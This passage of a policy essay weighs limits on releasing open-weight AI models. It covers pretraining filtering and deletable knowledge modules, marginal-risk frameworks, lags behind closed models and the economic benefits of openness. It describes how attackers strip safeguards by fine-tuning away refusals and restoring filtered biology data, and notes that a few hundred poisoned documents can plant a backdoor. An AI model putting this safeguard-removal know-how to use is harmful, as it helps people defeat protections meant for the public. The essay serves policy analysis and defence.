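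They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, it took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million when a standard "unlearning" method was added after training, and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression. The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew with the size of the model, from about three times at 113 million weights to about 20 times at a billion. General ability hardly changed, although performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell somewhat.

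The improvement is twentyfold, but 2.09 million tokens is still only roughly the text of twenty novels, or about 0.01 per cent of the data used to train the model. The result supports doing safety work early in training more than it supports the belief that anyone has made a model safe to publish.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering gives everyone the same model, including the vaccine researchers who need the knowledge it removes. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both models from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, which did the research in collaboration with Anthropic.

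A method called GRAM adds a module to the model for each sensitive subject, consisting of a small group of extra weights in every layer. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general weights learn as usual. When it trains on virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to make predictions, but every batch updates the module while only some batches update the general weights. Knowledge of virology therefore accumulates mostly in the module. After training, the developer can leave the module in for a vetted laboratory and delete it from the copy that everyone else gets.

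The researchers first tried this on children's stories, treating topics such as aliens as the sensitive subjects. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each module can be kept or deleted, so the developer can make 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and this held in a further series of models with up to 5 billion weights.

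GRAM did better than filtering when the labels on the data were incomplete, as they usually would be in practice. With half the labels missing, the filtered model still predicted the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its training. GRAM reduced that figure to 60 per cent, a clear improvement, but a good deal of the ability to predict those subjects remained after the deletion.

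The recovery test was mild, because Roland and colleagues gave their attacker only about half a million tokens for each subject. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computing could partly restore even a filtered model. Their results also compare the filtered model only with an ordinary model of the same size. In a summary of the work, they caution that larger models remain better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms, which is what matters for the risk of a virus.

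Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks, and nobody yet knows whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Amodei nevertheless mentioned the research in his July statement for Anthropic as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

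For open weights, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing, since anyone who received the complete file could use all of them. The complete version would still exist on the developer's servers, and perhaps at the vetted laboratories, where a thief could steal it. Filtering avoids that risk because it leaves no complete version.

### What an attacker has to spend

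Enough further training can undo any of these protections, so the useful measure of a safeguard is how much data, computing power and skill an attacker needs to defeat it.

The cost of computing is the easiest to estimate, and it is low. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost less than $150 at $4 per chip-hour. The same number of tokens would require about 15 times as much computing on a model the size of Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights for each token, so the attack would cost about $2,000 at the same efficiency. This is a rough guess, since a frontier model might need more tokens to recover what it lacked, and the attacker would have to rent enough chips to hold the model. Still, the cost would have to be much higher to deter a well-funded group.

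Data may be a bigger obstacle, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how big. Much of what a filter removes from the training data comes from published papers, which an attacker can collect again. But the attacker needs some expertise to know which papers to collect and to check that the model has learned the right things from them.

Attackers' skill is harder to quantify. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort attackers into four levels, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3. They warn that a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Making a safeguard hard to remove therefore protects the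 public only until someone capable of removing it shares the altered model.

How long filtering appears to last can depend heavily on the test used to decide when it has failed. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens, whereas in *Deep Ignorance* it still held after about 3,000 times as many. The models and subjects differed, but so did the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a filtered model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it could answer specific questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of a field long before it learns the facts. A regulator would care whether the restored model helps someone complete a dangerous task, which neither study tested.

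A credible measurement of a model's resistance would come from a team independent of the developer. The team would count only attacks that left the model useful, and would report the easiest one it found and how much data, computing and expertise it took. The result would still be an upper limit on the model's resistance, since somebody else might find an easier attack. Few developers come close to this. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

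The value of a safeguard that is expensive to undo also depends on what else attackers can get. If restoring what was filtered out of a model costs $50,000 but a similar unfiltered model is free, attackers will download the unfiltered one.

### Biology and hacking

Filtering suits biology fairly well because much of the dangerous knowledge is specific facts found in a limited set of specialist documents. A model trained without those documents can still be good at law, programming and most of science. Filtering mainly disadvantages biologists, and GRAM might eventually reduce that disadvantage.

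Hacking is different because useful and harmful skills overlap heavily. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw first has to find it and understand what an attacker could do with it. Much of a model's hacking ability also comes from general programming skill, so removing everything relevant would ruin the product. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't solve it, because the module was trained on research papers and tested on how well the model predicted more of them. Deleting the module might leave the model's ability to break into a computer largely intact.

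A lasting safeguard seems most achievable in biology, and it would also be worth most there. Protecting a population takes far longer than patching software, and Amodei fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials.

A government could reasonably expect the developer of a frontier open-weight model to filter hazardous biology from the training data now, since filtering is cheap and seems to do little damage to other abilities. But the government should not yet treat filtering as sufficient evidence that a model is safe to publish. The public experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K3 and mostly tested harmless substitutes for the dangerous knowledge. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the available protections for open-weight models as immature, and later results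 have been improvements on a small scale. A developer that wanted an exemption would need to show that its own model withstood a serious independent attack, including one that supplied the documents removed by filtering.

For hacking, no method comes close to justifying an exemption. Delaying the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, only buys defenders time.

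## How much risk one more release adds

Releasing a dangerous model can add very little danger if attackers already have something just as good. The fifth premise of the argument for limits concerns only the harm that a release adds, so testing it requires estimating what people could do without that release.

### Marginal risk

Researchers call the added harm marginal risk. For any one release,

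marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not.

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. It is not zero without the release, because people still have older models, search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. Suppose criminals run 1,000 email scams in a year, and 100 would succeed with the tools they already have. If a new model raises that to 104, its marginal risk is four successful scams, even if the criminals used it in all 1,000.

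The standard account is the six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It builds on an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
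2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to that risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition, including with new tools.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They argued that those analyses did not, on their own, show that open models had made anything worse, but they did not conclude that the analyses were wrong.

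They also worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite results. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but people could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, and non-experts could then run the result on a laptop. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, since attackers and defenders both had automated tools already and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models for this. The hacking tests of 2026 have made the second finding out of date.

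How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow a comparison with the world as it is, or with an alternative such as offering the same model only as a hosted service. Kimi K3 got further through a simulated attack than the best earlier open-weight model, but not as far as the best closed models. Its release therefore added some risk if the baseline is other open-weight models. If the baseline includes closed models, the added risk depends on how well their safeguards hold.

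The framework cannot settle a release decision by itself, as its creators acknowledge. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it leaves out dangers nobody has foreseen.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI used marginal risk to help decide whether to release gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which is of little use when anyone can remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

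The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist questions, including some that involved finding deliberate errors in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a program or decode something to recover a hidden string of text.

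The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

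It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though often by a small margin. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on one internal test, slightly beat DeepSeek's model on another, and was statistically indistinguishable from all three rivals on a third. It led clearly only in fixing unpublished laboratory protocols that had gone wrong. Even there, every model scored below the 36.4 per cent reached by a strong human expert, according to OpenAI's model card.

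The hacking training achieved little. On professional-level puzzles, the altered model scored 3 points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably set off alarms on a live network. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, which more hacking practice did not fix.

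OpenAI published gpt-oss after Wallace and colleagues concluded that doing so might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The study is a good model for other developers, although some of its comparisons are weaker than they look. The researchers did not give the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. The biology tests used a version of o3 that had no refusals and was not available to the public, so gpt-oss's lower scores are poor evidence that its release added no risk. They are better evidence of how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms, because OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

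The true ceiling may also be higher than they found. Their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent.

Marginal risk can mislead because it falls when other companies release capable models first, even if the model being assessed is as dangerous as before. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the testing and scored so well that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance in biology.

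### When small steps add up

If every developer compares its model with whatever is already public, each release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push abilities to a high or critical level without any single release looking like a big step. Tse and colleagues share the concern and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

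Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5 per cent over what is already public, and ten developers in turn publish models exactly at that limit. The total is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

so the risk has risen by 63 per cent, although every release passed. By the fifteenth release it has more than doubled.

This assumes that the increases multiply and that defences do not improve. If better defences cut the risk by 5 per cent after each release, the risk after ten releases is 1.05¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.98 times its starting level. The objection is therefore strongest where models improve faster than people can adapt. It also applies when two developers finish similar models in the same month. Each can truthfully argue that its release will add almost nothing because the other is about to publish, so both publish.

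A regulator could use a fixed baseline, measuring every release against what was public on a set date. If the limit were 20 per cent above the baseline risk, the fourth release in the example would fail, since 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. But this would hold developers responsible for risk that others created. If somebody has already published a model that raises the risk to 30 per cent above the baseline, blocking a slightly weaker one prevents very little.

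Another reply is to set an absolute threshold, a level of danger at which a developer doesn't release a model, whatever its rivals have done. OpenAI's "High" rating is meant to work roughly like this, although its definition refers to "counterfactual" help, meaning help beyond what a novice could get otherwise. This threshold stays fixed only if the definition also specifies which other tools the novice has. Otherwise each new open model makes the next one look less helpful.

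Tse and colleagues propose "red lines", levels of ability at which a developer suspends a release, and would set them lower for open weights than for hosted models. They would judge a model by what a well-equipped attacker could get it to do after further training. They would also consider how well society could absorb the harm, so a model too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable later, once defences had improved.

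Their advice on testing is more likely to loosen over time. It reserves the most intensive checks for open models more capable than the best closed ones, and allows lighter checks for open models well below that level. As closed models improve, the lighter checks come to cover models that would have led the field a year or two earlier.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single developer, which can't control what others publish. A government can bind many developers at once and should care more about total risk, so an absolute threshold suits it better. That threshold will still do little about abilities that people can already download elsewhere.

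### How far behind are open weights?

Marginal risk also depends on what other developers will publish soon. If a rival will release a comparable model in six months, withholding a model can keep its capabilities out of circulation for six months at most.

UK AISI estimated this gap for hacking in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest eight call for an expert with ten or more years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

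The gap was wider on the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. UK AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes only the best open-weight model. The institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months.

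The open models were also much cheaper. A full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. An attacker who can make 45 attempts for the price of one may accept a model that is several months behind, at least where failed attempts go unnoticed.

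UK AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. When a model stalled partway through, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The costs are based on advertised prices, and the results don't cover biology. They also don't predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had measured.

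Several other estimates exist, most of them newer. The research organisation Epoch AI measured the average gap in general ability in October 2025 and again in May 2026. In October 2026 it published a separate figure for hacking, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks open and closed models can complete, as described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The most recent figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which takes each open model's score on the day its weights appeared and finds when a public closed model first reached it.

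| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
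| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo at release | 175 days |

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind on general ability, but it scored less than half as much as the leading American models on the browser-attack test. The lag varies among other skills too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in working out furniture assembly from photographs.

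The figures show no clear trend in the gap between open and closed models. Mozilla calculates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would catch up within about a year. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew slightly between its two measurements. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

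A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability if models are improving quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's data up to May don't support this, since the gap on its index was 7 points when the lag was three months and 8 points when it was four. His remark is more plausible for hacking, given the jumps in April 2026.

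Raschka's method measures from the day a closed model becomes public, though laboratories may have had the same ability earlier in private. Defenders' time to prepare runs from when they can use the closed model until attackers can run an open one, which may be later than the day the weights appear. According to Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leading closed model.

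### What a delay is worth

If others will soon release open models with the same ability, restricting one model's weights delays public access to that ability. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

The value of that window depends on how fast people use it. Suppose a new model can break into 100,000 weakly defended company networks. If its weights come out today, criminals will get into 1 per cent of them at an average cost of $1 million, for a total loss of $1 billion. Suppose also that defenders fix a tenth of the remaining weak networks each month. After a five-month delay,

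100,000 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59,000

networks are still weak, and the loss falls to about $590 million. The delay has saved $410 million. If legitimate users lose $50 million for each month they go without the weights, the delay costs $250 million and leaves a net gain of $160 million.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The first month of delay saves $100 million and the fifth only $66 million, because fewer weak networks remain to be fixed. From the eighth month on, waiting costs more than it saves. If delay cost users more than $100 million a month, even the first month would cost more than it saved. A two-week delay like the one Z.ai imposed on GLM-5.3 would cut the loss by about 5 per cent.

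The saving disappears if defenders do nothing in the meantime, since the same attacks then happen five months later. Defenders might do nothing because nobody has warned them, or because they can't use the closed model to find their own weaknesses. The saving also disappears if comparable weights are already public. If a rival publishes after one month instead of five, the saving drops from $410 million to $100 million, and waiting beyond that month saves nothing more.

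Some preparations help only once they are complete. If replacing a power company's control system takes two years, a five-month delay doesn't protect the company. The same is true of much of the preparation for a new virus, though a few months might be enough to tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders. A short delay therefore helps more against hacking than against biological attacks.

### Who has to prove what

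The calculation assumed that the model was dangerous, but a government usually has to decide before anyone knows whether it is. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary prompted by the release of gpt-oss, argues that the law should allow powerful open models by default. Under its proposal, a government would restrict a model only if the risk is unacceptable, no less burdensome measure would reduce it, and the evidence meets a minimum standard of confidence.

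The commentary accepts that open models carry extra risks but treats developers' safeguards as one defence among many. Banks also block suspicious payments, security companies fix flaws, and suppliers control dangerous materials. The commentary points out that nobody would restrict electricity or the web without specific and compelling evidence of harm. It adds that keeping open models permanently behind the frontier would make everyone dependent on a few large companies.

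When the commentary appeared in August 2025, its claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages was reasonable. That is no longer true for hacking. The dispute over the burden of proof matters most for biology, where the evidence remains thin.

The main reply is that conclusive proof may come too late. The most convincing evidence that a model can help someone cause a disaster would be the disaster itself, and by then nobody could recall the weights. Careful experiments are also slow. Open models typically lag by three or four months, so they had probably caught up with the models used in the large laboratory trial of novices before its results came out.

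Proving safety is no easier. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers had to prove safety before publishing, they might never be able to publish a frontier model, even a harmless one.

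Neither side needs certainty, because how sure a government should be that a model is dangerous before delaying its release depends on what is at stake. In the example above, a five-month delay costs $250 million and saves $410 million if the model is dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 250 ÷ 410, or about 61 per cent. If the possible loss is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the required chance falls to about 6 per cent.

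The commentary fairly objects that this kind of arithmetic lets an official justify almost any restriction by guessing at a large enough catastrophe, so it matters how much confidence the estimates deserve. But ignoring low-confidence estimates altogether means treating the danger as zero, which is also a guess.

The standard of proof should also depend on what the government wants to do. The commentary itself would accept, if necessary, a duty to get outside tests before release, share the results with bodies such as UK AISI, and record the reasons for publishing. A delay with a fixed end date needs more justification than that but less than a ban, since a mistaken delay postpones release by only a few months. Repeated extensions would produce the lasting gap that the commentary objects to, so each one should require new evidence. Even a short delay is hard to defend for a model no more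 capable than those already public.

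## What wide release gives: competition, research, independence and defence

A release that adds danger can still be worth it if enough people gain from having the weights. According to the fifth premise, this is not true of the most capable models. Whether the premise is right depends on how large the gains are and how much of them people could get if the weights were not published.

The best-known statement of the gains is the open letter of 24 July 2026 to US policymakers, which Amodei answered. Its signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers more control and help those defending against hackers. They concede that the risks are real, but say prohibition is the wrong response. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235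 by early August, and Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and undercuts rivals who charge for access, as NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out. Anthropic, the only frontier developer that declined to sign, sells closed models and was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, yet both signed after the first version appeared. They gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

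### Cheaper models

Only the developer of a closed model and the partners it licenses can sell access to the model. In 2025 five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Sixteen offered DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and only DeepSeek had to recover the cost of training it. Competition among hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of computing.

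*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines prices and usage on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, or 87 per cent less. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition among hosts, but their data support this only weakly. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23, which means the number of hosts accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in how much computing the models need.

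Nagle and Yue estimated customers' savings from open models by calculating what users would pay if they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Total spending would rise by 1.0 to 3.5 per cent, or between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year when scaled up to the whole market.

They also estimated what customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week, they looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower on tests than some open model. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions and cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of two dollars. If everyone had switched in such cases, customers would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025, or roughly 70 per cent of all spending.

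The larger figure is what customers could have saved but did not. They kept paying for closed models that looked worse on paper, some presumably for good reasons, such as better support or distrust of a foreign supplier. Both figures rest on data from a platform that handles about 1 per cent of the market. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter.

The realised saving, between $29 million and $103 million a month for all open models together, is the better guide to what a limit would cost. The $50 million a month assumed in the delay example would therefore have been high for any single model in 2025, at least without counting fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines, which the study leaves out.

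Open models handled about a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 60 per cent of the tokens in American requests there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that American companies chose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

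OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they have chosen a service built for switching between models. Among large American companies, three providers still account for about 88 per cent of AI use through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). (Its author works for Reflection, which signed the letter.) However, neither figure includes use by companies that download a model and run it privately.

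Publishing a model's weights also increases the computing capacity available to run it. Moonshot alone could not meet the demand for Kimi K3, but other hosts could add their own chips once the weights were released.

The hosts competing to serve DeepSeek-V3 need not help pay to train DeepSeek's next model. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to developers, so they must have longer-term reasons to publish. Nvidia wants to sell more chips and Alibaba wants cloud customers, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are in a harder position.

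Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suspects that others cover part of open developers' costs. If Chinese laboratories distil American models, they benefit from training that closed developers paid for, and the Chinese state may cover some of the rest. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support. Today's prices may therefore be lower than open developers can sustain. But customers keep the models they have already downloaded and the money they have saved, even if a developer later raises prices or stops publishing.

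If the law restricted only the most capable models, older open ones would stay on the market. Customers would lose whatever the newest open model did better than the best one still allowed. Last year's open model may sort support tickets almost as well as this year's, but the loss could be large in programming, where a better model saves a highly paid person's time. Customers might also pay more for closed models. Nagle and Yue think cheap open alternatives hold those prices down, although they couldn't measure the effect.

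### Research that needs the weights

The text returned by a hosted service is enough to study whether a model refuses dangerous requests, gives biased answers or completes a simulated hack. UK AISI tests closed models in much this way.

Other research needs access to the model's internals. Interpretability researchers, for instance, record the numbers that the network produces at each layer as it reads a sentence, look for patterns that go with a particular idea or intention, and alter those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes. An ordinary hosted service exposes none of these numbers. Researchers who study tampering also need the weights, because they have to attack them as a criminal would. Hossain and colleagues could attack their models only because all of them were open.

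Open weights also let one team check another's work. A provider can change or retire a hosted model before anyone repeats an experiment on it, while published weights stay the same. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can use the weights to compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour. NDTV cites an August study that found open models in 44 per cent of this year's papers that used a single model family.

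Having the weights doesn't make a model transparent, however. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites research by Anthropic and UK AISI showing that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor in a model. Finding one in a finished model may be impossible. Researchers have had more success testing how models behave. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously insecure code when the prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet.

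Vetted access could replace much of what publication gives researchers. A developer could let approved scientists read a model's internal numbers remotely, or fine-tune a copy inside a secure facility. OpenAI has already deployed o3 on government chips at Los Alamos, so a closed developer can arrange this kind of access when it wants to. Hardly any university can run a model that needs 64 chips, so few people would lose much from a limit on the very largest models, and a public body could vet those people without much trouble.

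Vetted access is flawed because the developer usually decides who gets it. A researcher who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism of the company, and one with an unfashionable idea may never be admitted. A law could address this by letting a public body choose the researchers and guaranteeing their right to publish. Without such a law, limiting the release of weights would leave independent research on the strongest models dependent on the companies it examines.

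Research on older open models can only partly replace research on newer, restricted ones, because results from small models, such as findings on data filtering, may not hold for the largest models.

### Running a model without a provider

A company that uses a closed model has to trust the provider's promise not to look at its data. If it runs a model itself, it doesn't need that promise, because its data never leaves the company. AI Frontiers calls such promises "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with technical assurances.

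The company also decides when to change models. After the US order of June 2026 took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, the Turkish opinion piece *Who controls intelligence* (Daily Sabah, 2026) argued that no hospital, bank or ministry should base critical work on something another country can switch off overnight. The column also mentions that providers retire old versions on their own schedule. A clinic that has spent months checking how a model summarises patient notes would have to start again when that version is retired.

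Most users of open-weight models don't get these benefits in full. A business that buys Kimi K3 by the token from a hosting company hands over its data just as it would to OpenAI, although it can move to another host if it dislikes the terms. Running a model in-house takes hardware and specialists, as the column admits, and makes the business responsible for its own security. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for a flaw in a published model reaches only those who choose to install it.

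Confidential work often doesn't need a frontier model either. The Swiss canton of Ticino translates confidential documents with an adapted version of Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch and that performs well below the frontier. The adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). A limit on releasing the strongest models would not have affected this work. It would hurt organisations that need both secrecy and the strongest models, such as a drug company designing new molecules or a security team investigating a break-in.

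### Concentration of power

Supporters of open weights also make the political argument that nobody should be able to control a technology that everyone else depends on. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

One argument for wide release begins with a forecast that businesses and public agencies will come to need capable AI much as they now need electricity. AI Frontiers calls the resulting dependence on a few firms "digital feudalism". The forecast's timing may be wrong, but it is reasonable given how quickly companies are already building AI into ordinary work.

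The argument also assumes that a few companies will keep most of the market. The three largest providers' 88 per cent share supports this for now. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, predicts that the frontier laboratories will form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open models create more value in total, spread among many smaller firms. But three companies competing hard for customers are much less worrying than one, because Google and OpenAI can hardly raise prices at will while Anthropic sells something similar.

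Another claim is that the companies, or a government acting through them, could use that control against other people. The best evidence is the June order, which cut off customers around the world who had no say in Washington's decision. The cutoff was brief, and the government may have had good reasons, but anyone who had planned around those models learned that the US government could cut off their access.

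Publishing weights spreads power less than its supporters suggest. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets that model but not the means to make its successor. If Moonshot stops publishing weights, users have to wait for another company that has a few thousand chips and a reason to release its models. Running the largest models also takes scarce hardware, so some of the control passes from the developer to the owners of data centres. AI Frontiers accepts that if progress keeps depending on scale, only a few rich firms will be able to build such models. Even so, a customer who can choose among sixteen hosts is far better off than one with a single supplier.

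Critics reply that open weights also strengthen the people most likely to abuse power. Just Security (2026) argues that the Chinese military's adoption of Chinese open models threatens Americans. That example is weak support for limits on release, since the Chinese military could obtain a Chinese model's weights even if they weren't public.

The reply is stronger for authoritarian governments that can't train a frontier model themselves. A security ministry in such a country could use open weights to read intercepted messages or compile files on dissidents. A company hosting the model might refuse to serve the ministry, or close its account after discovering the purpose, but nobody can do either if the ministry runs a downloaded copy.

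On balance, the argument is a good reason to want capable open models from several developers in more than one country. It is a weaker reason to publish the most capable model as soon as it is ready, because an open model six months behind already limits how badly a monopolist can treat its customers. The Manhattan Institute's proposal follows a similar logic. It would protect American laboratories from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security, and in return they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks.

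### Countries without frontier laboratories

Most governments depend on the United States or China for AI. CNAS, a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects meant to reduce that dependence. It counted one in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026. Of the projects that build models and disclose their starting point, most fine-tune foreign open-weight models, and Meta's Llama is the most common base.

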